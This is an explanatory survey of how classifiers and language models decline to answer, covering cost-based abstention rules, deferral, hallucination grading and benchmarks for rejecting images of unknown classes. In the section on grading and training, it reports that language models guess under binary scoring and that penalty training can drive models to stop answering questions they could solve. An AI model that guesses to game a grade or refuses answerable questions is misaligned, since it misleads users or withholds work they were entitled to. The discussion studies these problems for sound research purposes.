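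The method doesn't change the system's decision but estimates the risk that it is wrong, so that a person can check the riskiest cases. If the system accepted an input, the risk is that the input is unknown or belongs to another known identity. If the system rejected it, the risk is that it belongs to a known identity. Another term flags rejected inputs of poor quality, such as a blurred photograph of a known person. Four weights set the importance of these terms, and Erlygin and colleagues tune them on labelled validation data.

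Tuning the weights, rather than setting them equal, raised the method's score on a face benchmark from 0.44 to 0.83 when 10% of unknown faces got through. On this scale, 0 means checking decisions in random order and 1 means checking all the wrong ones first. The method therefore still needs labelled examples from the setting where the system will work, even with an assumed prior. On questions from Yahoo Answers, nearly all the errors were rejections of known topics, and the tuned weights favoured catching those. The method then ranked wrongly accepted questions far worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.20.

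The assumption that unknown inputs are spread evenly also fits near unknowns poorly. Under it, the estimated chance that an input is unknown depends only on the input's position relative to the known identities, so a donkey that lands among the horses would get a low chance of being unknown.

### Setting an error rate instead of a cost

Selective classification, which El-Yaniv and Wiener formalised in 2010, doesn't require anyone to set a penalty for declining. The user picks an acceptable error rate, and the designer uses held-out examples to find the confidence threshold that meets it with the highest coverage, which is the share of examples accepted. For example, a threshold of 0.9 meets a 2% target if the classifier accepts 800 of 1,000 held-out animal photographs and mislabels 16 of those 800.

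Kim, Koo and Hwang (2021), in *A Unified Benchmark for the Unknown Detection Capability of Deep Neural Networks*, point out that work of this kind assumes that later inputs come from the same source as the training data. Conformal prediction, which returns a set of options rather than one, usually relies on a similar assumption. If the shelter later receives 1,000 similar photographs and 100 of donkeys, and 60 of the donkeys pass the threshold, 76 of 860 labels are wrong, an error rate of 8.8%, which is more than four times the target.

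Reported figures can hide this. The selective risk that Franc and colleagues use counts only errors on known inputs, so it would still be 2% here. They therefore report it together with the share of unknown inputs accepted. Using a method built for unknown inputs is only a partial solution. Kim and colleagues found that popular methods of this kind could make ordinary mistakes harder to catch, and that methods good at catching a classifier's own mistakes did poorly on unknown inputs.

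### Learning to defer

Chow's rule treats declining as equally costly for every input. If declining means passing the input to a person or a stronger model, the cost depends on how well they would handle it. In learning to defer, designers train a system to estimate this from past cases. If the classifier is right with probability *p*, the person is right with probability *m* and asking costs *a*, then deferring is better when

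$$m-p > a$$

Suppose the classifier has a 0.7 chance of being right about a photograph, the person has a 0.95 chance, and the penalty for asking the person is 0.1. Deferring is worthwhile because it raises the chance of being right by 0.25. On a badly blurred photograph, the chances might be 0.5 and 0.55, and the gain of 0.05 would be smaller than the penalty. Chow's rule with *c* set to 0.1 would have sent both photographs to the person.

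An inflated *p* also makes deferring to a person look less useful than it is. Suppose the person has a 0.98 chance of answering correctly for the horse photograph, with "none of these" allowed as an answer. With the softmax confidence of 0.95, deferring appears to raise the chance of a correct answer by only 0.03, too little to justify asking. With the corrected 0.61, the gain is 0.37.

The estimate of *m* has a similar weakness, because past cases that contain no teapots give the system no evidence that people recognise teapots easily. The answers available to the person or stronger model also matter. A larger classifier with the same three labels would also be wrong about the teapot, as would a person whose form offers only "cat", "dog" and "horse".

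### Grading that rewards guessing

Language models can decline by writing "I don't know", but they often produce plausible falsehoods, or hallucinations, instead. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that the usual way of grading models encourages this. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. Someone who guesses a stranger's birthday has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so guessing has an expected score of about 0.003, while "I don't know" scores zero. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best response under such grading, whatever the test-taker believes about the answer.

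The proof assumes that some response would earn the point. If a multiple-choice question has no correct option, guessing neither earns nor loses points, so a model that can't tell which questions these are still does best by answering all of them.

Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale and may give partial credit. They propose adding a penalty for errors and stating it in the instructions. For a confidence target *t*, a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*). If an answer has probability *q* of being right, its expected score is

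$$q-(1-q)\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{q-t}{1-t}$$

This is positive only when *q* is greater than *t*. The penalty is 1 for a target of 0.5, 3 for 0.75 and 9 for 0.9. (The preprint gives 2 for 0.75, but a penalty of 2 corresponds to a target of two thirds.)

The calculation is Chow's rule in another form, with *t* equal to 1 − *c*. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) tests systems that answer questions from supplied documents. It uses a penalty of 4, which makes answering worthwhile only at a confidence of 0.8 or higher. The systems were not told about the penalty, so the test measured their ordinary behaviour. Kalai and colleagues prefer to state the confidence target, because otherwise the difference between a cautious model and a bold one only reflects different assumptions about the penalty for errors.

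Several papers dispute how far incentives explain the problem or can solve it. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and rewards for guessing as causes but do not separate the two experimentally. Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) argue in *Incentives or Ontology?* that no reward can teach a transformer, the design behind most language models, when to abstain, because it has no access to its own uncertainty and must always continue the text. They recommend an outside program that checks each claim against a structured store of facts and blocks the ones that fail.

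The strong version of their argument seems wrong. "I don't know" is also a continuation of the text, and training can make a model use it selectively. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He et al., 2026) describes a four-billion-parameter model trained to follow a confidence target stated in the prompt. Raising the target from 0.1 to 0.9 increased abstentions from about 19% to 49%, averaged over eight benchmarks, and accuracy on the answered questions from about 68% to 81%. The model had therefore learned something about which of its answers were likely to be wrong, but its accuracy was still well below the 90% target.

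A penalty that works in theory can also fail in training. A common method samples several responses to each question and divides the differences in their scores by the spread of scores in the group. If a group contains only wrong answers and abstentions, this division gives the same result for a penalty of 1 as for a penalty of 9. He and colleagues found that most groups contained only one or two distinct scores, which explains why an earlier model had not followed its stated targets. They removed the division and scaled down the rewards at high targets as training went on.

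*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a worse failure. If answering every question loses points on average, training can make the model less likely to answer in general, including on questions it would get right. Once the model rarely answers, the training signal that could correct this almost disappears, and so does the effect of a standard safeguard meant to keep the model close to its original behaviour. In the paper's experiments, language models stopped answering within ten training steps, even on questions they could still solve. Their average score rose towards zero as this happened, so the training curve looked like progress.

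This collapse isn't inevitable. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) reports that larger penalties moved models from wrong answers towards abstention in an orderly way. Che and colleagues nevertheless recommend training the model to answer every question and report its confidence, using a scoring rule that rewards accurate reports. The deployed system can then apply whatever threshold suits the user. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains models to report confidence on the same principle.

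Penalties and thresholds don't provide the probability that none of the options fits. A model calibrated only on questions whose options include a right answer may still assign 0.95 confidence to an option when all of them are wrong. With a target of 0.8, it would then answer, just as the animal classifier would label the horse photograph.

### The cost of the fallback

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the paper by Kalai and colleagues, argues that hallucinations are avoidable because models can abstain. But a model that abstains will leave unanswered some questions it could have answered. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends measuring these avoidable refusals and coverage as well as unwarranted answers.

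Doing nothing can amount to choosing one of the options. If a spam filter declines to classify a message and leaves it in the inbox, the recipient gets the same result as if the filter had labelled it legitimate. Asking a person can cause delays, which grow with the number of requests. A sorter who can check 100 photographs a day will fall behind if the classifier sends 200.

A better rule therefore compares the expected loss of every available action, including each way of declining. Suppose the shelter's classifier also controls a feeder with cat food, dog food and horse feed. The animal from the horse photograph is at the feeder. It has a 0.61 chance of being a horse and a 0.36 chance of not being a cat, dog or horse. The loss is 1 for giving the wrong food, 0.5 for leaving the animal unfed until morning, and 0.2 by day or 0.6 at night for calling a keeper. In the last column, the loss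 for giving the wrong food is 3 if the animal is not a cat, dog or horse.

| Action | Expected cost by day | Expected cost at night | Expected cost at night if the wrong food harms unknown animals more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give horse feed | 0.39 | 0.39 | 1.10 |
| Call a keeper | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Leave the animal unfed | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

During the day, the system should call the keeper. At night, it should give the animal the horse feed, even though there is a more than one in three chance that no food on its list is right. But if the wrong food is especially harmful to unknown animals, it should leave the animal unfed until morning.

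## Benchmark tests of rejecting images from unknown classes

The best rule for declining requires estimating how likely it is that none of the options fits, which can't be done from images of known classes alone. Researchers have proposed dozens of substitutes for this estimate, most of which can be calculated from a trained classifier. To compare them, researchers train a classifier on a fixed set of classes and test it on new images of those classes mixed with images of other classes. Each method scores every image, and a good method usually gives higher scores to images of the known classes.

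### Choosing the unknown images

*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) compared about 40 methods in this way. Its largest test uses ImageNet-1K, which has 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. The known test images are 45,000 more photographs from these classes. The unknown images come from five other collections, which the benchmark divides into near and far groups. The near group contains SSB-hard, with 49,000 images from 980 other ImageNet categories, and NINCO, with 5,879 hand-selected images. The far group contains iNaturalist (nature photographs), Textures (close-ups of surfaces) and OpenImage-O (varied everyday photographs).

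Tests differ in how they separate near unknowns from far ones. The benchmark's first version, *OpenOOD* (2022), counted unknown images as near if they differed from the known ones only in class, and as far if they also clearly differed in style. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, the objects in CIFAR-100 are near unknowns and photographs of house numbers are far ones. ImageNet's 1,000 classes are too varied for such a division, so Zhang and colleagues checked how well existing detectors did on each collection of unknown images and put the harder collections in the near group. Detectors therefore do worse on ImageNet's near unknowns partly because those collections were chosen for being harder.

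The choice of unknown images can matter more than the choice of method. In *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), the softmax confidence of one network had an AUROC of 0.72 on SSB-hard, 0.82 on NINCO and 0.90 on iNaturalist. Zhang and colleagues left out two collections used in earlier tests because their images contain obvious artifacts that make detection trivial. They also removed 1,203 images that overlapped with the CIFAR classes from one set of unknowns. Some earlier researchers had tuned their methods on the same unknown images they used for testing, which inflates results, so the benchmark provides separate unknown images for tuning.

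*Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques* (Bisgin, Palechor and colleagues, 2024) splits ImageNet's classes into known and unknown in three ways to vary the difficulty. In the easiest test, the known classes are dogs and the unknown ones are things like devices, vehicles and food. In a harder one, the known classes are hunting dogs and the unknown ones are other four-legged animals. In the hardest, known and unknown classes come from the same broad groups and probably share features such as texture.

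### Scores from the logits

In 2017, Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the standard baseline, the maximum softmax probability, which is the classifier's confidence. The hope is that the classifier will spread probability over several classes when given an unknown image, so that no class gets much.

Two later scores skip the division that makes softmax probabilities sum to 1. Maximum logit is the highest raw score. The energy score uses the logarithm of the softmax denominator, also called log-sum-exp. Energy is defined as the negative of this number, but the table omits the minus sign so that images that look known score higher. The table applies maximum softmax probability and these two scores to the two lists of animal logits that softmax could not distinguish.

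| Score | Formula | Logits (2, 1, 0) | Logits (−8, −9, −10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | $\max_i p_i$ | 0.665 | 0.665 |
| Maximum logit | $\max_i z_i$ | 2 | −8 |
| Log-sum-exp | $\log \sum_i e^{z_i}$ | 2.41 | −7.59 |

With a threshold of 0, maximum logit and log-sum-exp would both accept the first image and reject the second, which no threshold on softmax probability could do.

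The three scores are closely related. Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula gives

$$\max_i z_i = \log \sum_i e^{z_i} + \log \max_i p_i$$

For the first list, 2 = 2.41 − 0.41. Maximum logit therefore combines the overall level of the logits with the confidence of the top class, while log-sum-exp leaves out the confidence term. The two scores can differ widely when there are many classes. With 1,000 classes, log-sum-exp is 6.91 both when every logit is 0 and when one logit is 6.91 and the others are far below zero. Maximum logit is 0 in the first case and 6.91 in the second.

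Neither score is guaranteed to identify images from unknown classes, because cross-entropy training doesn't set the common level of the logits. In a ReLU network, both scores can grow without limit far from the training data, while softmax confidence approaches 1.

Several newer methods adjust the network's internal features before calculating an energy score. For example, ReAct caps unusually large features, and ASH removes most of an image's features and rescales the rest.

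### Scores based on distance

Bendale and Boult designed OpenMax to compare an image's whole pattern of logits with the usual pattern for a class. A photograph of a hammerhead shark tends to produce high logits for other sharks, whales and large fish as well, but not for baseballs. If an image has a high hammerhead logit without the rest of the pattern, it probably doesn't show a hammerhead.

The preparation uses only training images that the network classified correctly:

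1. Average the logits of each class's images to get a typical pattern.
2. Measure how far each image lies from the average for its class.
3. Fit a Weibull distribution, a curve suited to extreme values, to the largest of those distances.

For a new image, the curve for class *i* turns its distance *d*ᵢ from that class's average into a probability *F*ᵢ(*d*ᵢ) that the image is an outlier. OpenMax then revises the logits of the few highest-scoring classes:

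$$\hat z_i = z_i\,\bigl(1 - r_i F_i(d_i)\bigr), \qquad \hat z_0 = \sum_i (z_i - \hat z_i)$$

The weight *r*ᵢ is smaller for lower-ranked classes. Whatever the known classes lose goes to an extra option, numbered 0, which means "unknown". A softmax over all the revised logits gives the final probabilities, and the system rejects the image if "unknown" wins or if the winner's probability is below a threshold. (The algorithm printed in the paper has the complement of *F*, which would penalise the most typical images, but the accompanying text describes the version above.)

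Suppose the teapot has logits of 2 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for horse, and a 0.9 probability of being an outlier for cat. If OpenMax revises only the top class, with full weight, the cat logit falls to 0.2 and "unknown" gets 1.8. The probabilities become 0.11 for cat, 0.25 for dog, 0.09 for horse and 0.55 for unknown, so the system rejects the teapot.

The multiplication lowers the top logit only if that logit is positive. With logits of (−8, −9, −10), the same calculation would raise cat's logit to −0.8 and give "unknown" −7.2, so cat would win with a probability of 0.998. Real networks usually give their top class a positive logit, so this may rarely matter.

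Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on 80,000 images: 50,000 from the 1,000 known classes, 15,000 from 360 other categories, and 15,000 artificial "fooling" images that other researchers had generated to get a high score for some class. OpenMax handled 3,450 more images correctly than softmax with its best threshold, a gain of 4.3 percentage points. It did especially well on fooling images, so the gain on natural photographs may have been smaller.

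Other methods measure distance using the features from which the network computes its logits. The Mahalanobis score is

$$M(x) = \min_c\,(\phi-\mu_c)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(\phi-\mu_c)$$

where φ is the image's feature vector, μ_c is the average for class *c*, and Σ describes how features vary around those averages. A difference counts for more in directions where training images vary little. For instance, a difference of 2 adds 16 to the score if the standard deviation in that direction is 0.5, but only 0.25 if it is 4. A variant called relative Mahalanobis subtracts the distance to the average of all training images, which discounts features that vary a lot in every class.

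The nearest-neighbour score is the distance to the *k*-th closest training image, where the designer chooses *k*. It doesn't assume that each class forms a single cluster around its average. However, the system must store the features of its training images, which takes memory and, as Zhang and colleagues note, exposes them to privacy attacks.

ViM combines features and logits. It first finds the directions in which the training features vary most, then measures the length *r* of the part of the new image's features that lies outside those directions. This residual would be small for a typical training image. ViM multiplies it by a constant α, which makes it comparable in size to a typical top logit, and treats the result as the logit of an extra option:

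$$\text{ViM}(x) = \frac{e^{\alpha r}}{e^{\alpha r} + \sum_i e^{z_i}}$$

With animal logits of (2, 1, 0), a scaled residual of 1 gives the extra option a probability of 0.20, and a residual of 5 gives it 0.93. If the logits are (−8, −9, −10), even a residual of 1 gives it 0.9998. This option's score depends on the image, unlike that of the shopper's "neither" option, which is fixed at 0.

### Training on images that fit no class

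All of these scores work with an ordinary classifier. A second approach also trains the classifier on images from some classes that it should reject. The simplest version adds a background class, a none-of-the-above option with its own logit. Object detectors have used one for years to reject parts of a picture that contain nothing of interest.

Dhamija and colleagues argue that a background class is needlessly restrictive because it forces all unknown images into one region of the feature space, however different they are from one another. Their Entropic Open-Set loss adds no new option. Known images keep the usual cross-entropy loss, and for each training image that fits no class the loss is

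$$J_E = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log p_i$$

This loss is lowest when all *K* classes have the same probability. For a teapot with probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, the loss is 1.41, and it falls to 1.10 if each of the three animals gets one third. Outlier exposure, which Hendrycks and colleagues introduced in 2019, trains classifiers towards equal probabilities in much the same way, using a large collection of unrelated images.

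Equal probabilities still leave the common level of the logits open, so the Objectosphere loss adds a term that controls the length of the feature vector φ:

$$J_R = J_E + \lambda \begin{cases} \max(\xi - \lVert\phi\rVert,\,0)^2 & \text{for known images}\\ \lVert\phi\rVert^2 & \text{for images that fit no class}\end{cases}$$

The Objectosphere loss penalises known images with features shorter than the threshold ξ and pushes the features of other training images towards zero. If the network adds no biases, zero features mean zero logits for every class, so training sets an absolute reference point. In the handwriting experiment, an ordinary network gave digits an average feature length of 95 and unfamiliar characters 32. With the Objectosphere loss, the averages were 77 and 2.

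In that experiment, Dhamija and colleagues used Latin letters as training examples of what to reject, and tested on Devanagari characters. The correct classification rate is the share of known images that the system both accepts and labels correctly. With the threshold set to let through 1% of the Devanagari characters, this rate was 8% for ordinary softmax training, 75% with a background class, 96% with the Entropic Open-Set loss and 97% with the Objectosphere loss.

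The gains were much smaller for colour photographs. The known classes came from CIFAR-10, and half of the broad categories in CIFAR-100 supplied the training examples of images to reject. On house numbers, again with 1% let through, the rate of correct classification was 46% with ordinary training, 48% with the background class, 51% with the Objectosphere loss and only 43% with the Entropic Open-Set loss. On the other half of CIFAR-100, whose images resemble the training images more, all three methods beat ordinary training by between 11 and 13 percentage points.

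Training images that are hard to tell from the known classes seem to be the most useful for teaching a classifier to reject unknown ones. Dhamija and colleagues found that a digit classifier trained to reject letters also rejected photographs, but that one trained to reject photographs did not reject letters.

Bisgin and colleagues measured the transfer on a larger scale. They trained classifiers to reject some ImageNet classes, then tested them on new images from those classes and on images from classes not used in training. The table shows the correct classification rate when 10% of the unknown images are wrongly accepted, with softmax confidence as the score for accepting or rejecting an image.

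| Known classes | Unknown test images | Ordinary training | Background class | Entropic Open-Set loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | Classes used in training (other four-legged animals) | 44% | 62% | 68% |
| Dogs | New classes (devices, vehicles, food and so on) | 55% | 55% | 67% |
| Hunting dogs | Classes used in training (other hunting dogs) | 34% | 47% | 61% |
| Hunting dogs | New classes (other four-legged animals) | 44% | 40% | 48% |
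| Mixed groups | Classes used in training (same groups) | 43% | 56% | 66% |
| Mixed groups | New classes (same groups) | 54% | 55% | 57% |

On classes seen in training, the Entropic Open-Set loss added between 22 and 27 percentage points. On new classes, it added 12 points in the easiest test but only 4 and 3 in the other two. The background class added almost nothing on new classes and made results worse in the hunting-dog test. Designers who can predict the unwanted images should clearly include them in training, but these results suggest that doing so helps little with unknowns nobody anticipated, especially those similar to the known classes.

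Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern with outlier exposure on CIFAR-100. Its AUROC on near unknowns was 0.88, the best of any method, compared with 0.80 for plain softmax confidence. The outlier images used in training closely resembled one of the two near test sets. On far unknowns its AUROC was 0.81, and several methods that don't train on outliers did better. Zhang and colleagues didn't test outlier exposure on ImageNet-1K because it is hard to find training images that don't overlap with the unknown test images.

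### Comparing images with class names

Image-text models let a designer describe unknown classes in words instead of collecting pictures of them. The best known is CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned pictures from the internet. One part of the model turns a picture into a vector, another does the same for a text, and training brings the vectors of matching pairs close together. To classify a photograph, a program compares its vector with those of phrases such as "a photo of a cat". The similarities, divided by a temperature, serve as logits, so a designer can set up a new classifier by typing a list of names.

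Such a classifier has the same problem as any other softmax classifier. Suppose a teapot photograph has similarities of 0.25, 0.24 and 0.23 to the three animal names. With a temperature of 0.01, the logits are 25, 24 and 23, and the probability of "cat" is again 0.665. MCM, an early detection score for these models, is this maximum probability.

NegLabel adds a large set of negative labels, which are words for things that are not on the list. It takes them from WordNet, a dictionary-like database, choosing words with meanings far from all the class names. The score is the known classes' share of the total:

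$$s(x) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{z_i}}{\sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{z_i} + \sum_{j=1}^{M} e^{\hat z_j}}$$

Here the *ẑ*ⱼ are the logits of the *M* negative labels. If "teapot" is one of them and its similarity to the photograph is 0.30, the animals' share is 0.01 and the system rejects the photograph. If no label describes teapots and there is a single negative label with a similarity of 0.20, the share is 0.996. A thousand negative labels with that similarity would lower the share to 0.18, because many weak matches add up.

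Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts*, point out that weak matches can also add up for known images. Sometimes a single unsuitable label is enough to make a known image look unknown. In one example, a picture of a triceratops matched "Amauropelta", a genus of ferns, better than it matched "triceratops". They attribute this to NegLabel choosing words by comparing them with class names. CLIP's training compares words with pictures, so a word can be far from every class name and still be close to a photograph of a known class.

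InterNeg averages the vectors of some photographs from each class. It keeps a word as a negative label only if the word is further from every class's average than that class's own name is. While running, it also turns images it confidently rejects into additional negative labels. Compared with earlier methods, InterNeg lowered FPR95 by 3.5 percentage points on four sets of far unknowns and raised AUROC by 0.055 on near ones.

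A related method, EOE, uses a language model to suggest things that people might confuse with the known classes. For the animal classifier, the model might suggest "donkey", which NegLabel would probably exclude because its meaning is too close to "horse". Both methods rely on a guess about what the unknown images will show, although words are easier to collect than pictures.

### Results on ImageNet

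Zhang and colleagues tested the scores on ImageNet-1K with ResNet-50, a network from 2015 that remains a common reference. The table gives average AUROC.

| Score | Near unknowns | Far unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.760 | 0.852 |
| Maximum logit | 0.765 | 0.896 |
| Energy | 0.759 | 0.895 |
| OpenMax | 0.748 | 0.893 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.554 | 0.743 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.770 | 0.864 |
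| Nearest neighbour | 0.711 | 0.902 |
| ViM | 0.721 | 0.927 |
| ReAct | 0.774 | 0.937 |
| ASH | 0.782 | 0.957 |

On far unknowns, most of the alternatives clearly beat softmax confidence. Using the level of the logits instead of their differences improved results by about four points on far unknowns but made almost no difference on near ones, where the best score in the table gained only about two points. ViM and the nearest-neighbour score did well on far unknowns but were worse than softmax confidence on near ones. The best result on near unknowns in the comparison, 0.822, came from combining ASH with AugMix, a training method that shows the network altered versions of each photograph.

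Bisgin and colleagues tested all 15 combinations of three training methods and five scores and reached much the same conclusion. When the known classes were dogs and 1% of images from new unknown classes were accepted, ordinary training with softmax confidence had a correct classification rate of 32%. Maximum logit raised this to 50%, and the Entropic Open-Set loss with OpenMax raised it to 59%. In the hardest test, with 10% accepted, the best combination reached 57%, compared with 54% for the baseline.

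They also strongly advise against ranking methods by AUROC. In the hardest test, maximum logit had a higher AUROC than softmax confidence (0.84 against 0.80) but a lower correct classification rate (52% against 54%). AUROC gives weight to thresholds that nobody would use and doesn't measure whether accepted images get the right label.

Rankings also change with the network. Zhang and colleagues found that ASH and ReAct, the two best scores on ResNet-50, did much worse on transformers, a newer type of network. *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* reports that on the transformer Swin-T, ASH had an AUROC between 0.42 and 0.47 on all five sets of unknown images, which is worse than guessing. Overall, the transformers were no better at detection than ResNet-50, although they classified about 81% of known images correctly, compared with 76% for ResNet-50.

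A test on wildlife photographs shows that changing the list of known classes can have a similar effect. For *Nearest-Class Mean and Logits Agreement for Wildlife Open-Set Recognition*, Huo, Muthivhi and colleagues (2025) trained one classifier on African animals and another on Swedish ones, using the same pretrained network to extract features. They tested both on largely the same unknown species, such as giraffes, zebras and baboons. Of nine scores, PostMax came first for the African classifier with an AUROC of 0.94 and seventh for the Swedish one with 0.81. NNGuide came first for the Swedish classifier with 0.98 but was slightly worse than softmax confidence for the African one.

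Huo and colleagues propose a score that was near the top in both cases. It compares the classifier's probabilities with a second set calculated from the image's distance to each class average, and is high when the two sets agree and both favour one class. For the African classifier, however, the score beat softmax confidence by only 0.003.

Recent results show that images from unknown classes are still hard to reject when they resemble known classes. On Swin-T, the score proposed in *Vendi Novelty Scores* had the lowest average false-positive rate of the twelve methods in the paper's comparison, 39% against 58% for softmax confidence. Its rate was 15% on iNaturalist but 70% on SSB-hard, where the unknown classes are closer to the known ones.

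*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) presents what may be the most difficult test so far, built from mistakes in ImageNet itself. Earlier researchers had relabelled ImageNet's 50,000 validation images and found 2,597 that they couldn't assign to any of the 1,000 classes. Trained annotators re-examined these using AI descriptions and reverse image searches, and identified 655 that show something definite outside the list. One shows a Denison barb, a fish that ImageNet had labelled as an electric ray. These images were collected in the same way as the known ones, so a detector can't rely on differences in style, and people had already mistaken them for one of the classes.

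Rozumnyi and colleagues tried 21 scores on eight classifiers. The best pairing was DINOv3, a seven-billion-parameter network, with relative Mahalanobis distance computed after scaling all feature vectors to the same length. Its FPR95 was 64%, meaning it accepted almost two thirds of the unknown images at the threshold that accepts 95% of known ones. With ResNet-50, the best score accepted 80%. For at least one image-text model, the best of seven scores without negative labels accepted 87%. No combination of model and score in the study, with or without negative labels, had an FPR95 below 51%. For EVA02-L, a strong network, the lowest FPR95 on these images was 3.8 times the lowest on NINCO.

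### What the choice of test images leaves out

Most of these tests contain only clean examples of the known classes, which inflates the scores of detectors that react to anything unusual. Zhang and colleagues added blurred and noisy photographs, drawings and other unusual pictures of ImageNet's classes, which the classifier should still accept. On unknown classes similar to the known ones, the AUROC of softmax confidence fell from 0.76 to 0.61, and most other methods also lost more than 0.10. A detector with a good benchmark result might therefore reject a charcoal sketch of a known class, such as a cat, as well as images from unknown classes.

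Tests also tend to leave out images on which people disagree. Rozumnyi and colleagues dropped 980 of their 2,597 candidates because the annotators couldn't agree on a label. The earlier researchers had judged 474 of the candidates to be outside all 1,000 classes, but the new annotators found one of the classes in 197 of them. A deployed system would also receive disputed images, but benchmarks of this kind can't measure how well it handles them because there is no agreed answer to compare with.

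Benchmark results are harder to interpret for large pretrained models. CLIP, for example, was probably trained on pictures of most of the objects that these benchmarks treat as unknown, along with their names, so its results would measure how well it rejects familiar objects that are missing from the list. Zhang and colleagues found that CLIP was much better than an ordinary classifier on far unknowns, with mixed results on near ones, but these findings may not hold for objects that were also absent from its training data.

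The benchmark's proportions also don't come from any real setting. Researchers selected the 980 unknown categories in SSB-hard, and the average for near unknowns gives it the same weight as NINCO, which has about an eighth as many images. An animal shelter couldn't use these figures to work out how many donkeys its classifier would label as horses. It would need photographs of the animals that people bring in, including kinds that aren't on the classifier's list.

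## Experiments on what the rejection scores measure

Benchmarks rank rejection scores but don't show why some work better than others. Some researchers have looked for the reasons by varying a single factor, such as the classifier's accuracy, the similarity of the unknown classes or the features a score uses.

### Accuracy on the known classes

Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, found that classifiers that are better at telling their known classes apart also tend to handle unknown ones better, though one might expect them to be too specialised to do so. They trained a small network in three ways on standard collections of small images, holding back some classes as unknowns. The correlation between accuracy on the known classes and AUROC was 0.95. For many types of network trained on ImageNet, it was 0.88 when the unknown classes resembled the known ones and 0.63 when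 they didn't. Among ResNets alone, it was at least 0.99.

Vaze and colleagues then tried to improve rejection by improving accuracy. They trained an ordinary softmax classifier for longer, altered its training images in more varied ways and used label smoothing, which moves a little of each label's probability to the other classes. On a test with 20 known and 180 unknown classes, softmax confidence reached an AUROC of 0.827, compared with 0.577 in earlier work. The published scores for two specialised methods were 0.782 and 0.793. When they gave one of those methods the same improvements, its average over six tests was almost identical to that of the ordinary classifier with maximum logit. Some of the progress credited to specialised methods may therefore have come from better general training.

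The paper uses calibration to explain the correlation. Cross-entropy rewards accurate probabilities, so a better-trained classifier should be less confident when it is likely to be wrong, and its label for an image from an unknown class is always wrong. But calibration on known classes doesn't constrain the classifier's confidence on unknown ones, so this argument can't fully explain the correlation.

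The correlation also weakens among accurate classifiers. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) compared 56 versions of ResNet-50 that differed only in their training, averaging AUROC over 21 scores and eight sets of unknown images. AUROC rose with accuracy up to 76%, the level of the original training method (rank correlation 0.38). Above that, it fell very slightly (−0.08). Some techniques that raise accuracy, such as blending pairs of training photographs, made known and unknown images overlap more in the network's features. This made ReAct clearly worse but hardly affected some other scores.

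Li and colleagues plotted the AUROC of softmax confidence against accuracy for 54 networks and saw a similar change at about 75% accuracy. Below that, the relationship was nearly linear. Above it, results varied more and depended on the pretraining data. A few networks did much better than their accuracy predicted because their pretraining had included the supposedly unknown classes, a problem Vaze and colleagues had already found with a transformer. The relationship can also fail when the training labels contain mistakes. According to *When Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026), classifiers that were more robust to such mistakes were not consistently better at detecting unknown inputs.

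### The Semantic Shift Benchmark

Vaze and colleagues also questioned whether the usual tests measured recognition of new classes. In one test, a network learns airplanes, cars, ships and trucks, then has to reject bees, porcupines and babies. The network could succeed by reacting to differences in colour or background.

Their Semantic Shift Benchmark therefore includes three collections whose classes are all types of bird, all types of car or all types of aircraft. The bird photographs come with labels for 312 visual attributes, such as a hooked bill or a yellow breast. Vaze and colleagues used these labels to calculate how similar each unknown species is to the known ones, and sorted the unknown species into easy, medium and hard groups. A fourth part uses ImageNet, where similarity depends on the distance between two classes in a tree of categories. OpenOOD's SSB-hard images come from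 this part.

With a ResNet-50 and maximum logit, AUROC on birds was 0.883 for the easy group and 0.793 for the medium and hard groups combined. On aircraft, it was 0.907 and 0.823. The number of unknown classes affected AUROC much less than their similarity to the known classes. On ImageNet, going from 1,000 to 10,000 randomly chosen unknown classes lowered AUROC by about 0.006, while choosing 1,000 similar classes instead of dissimilar ones lowered it by 0.05 to 0.06.

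Bahavan, Xia and colleagues (2026) still use the benchmark in *SmoothOperator*. They take the earlier results as a sign that rejection depends heavily on the features a network learns. They adjust label smoothing for each training image, using less when another class is a close competitor. This raised both AUROC and accuracy on known classes, by up to 4.7%.

### Missing features and new features

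The familiarity hypothesis, proposed in 2022, is another possible explanation for why good classifiers reject well. A network trained on animals learns to detect features that help identify them, such as fur, hooves and pointed ears. A teapot has few of these features, so the network gives it low logits. According to the hypothesis, the score mainly reflects the absence of familiar features, and would be low whether or not the network detected the spout. A better classifier may have more specific feature detectors, which fewer unknown objects would activate.

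The paper that proposed the hypothesis first reports a count of strongly active features in a network trained on six of CIFAR-10's ten classes. Images of those six classes averaged about ten such features, and images of the other four about six. It then describes blurring the main object in photographs of known classes to find which features respond to that object. In the unknown image with the lowest top logit, weaker activity in features that normally signal a known object lowered the logit by 6.2 points compared with the average for known images, while all other features together lowered it by 1.3. Across 857 unknown images, the features that signal known objects accounted for nearly all the variation in the score.

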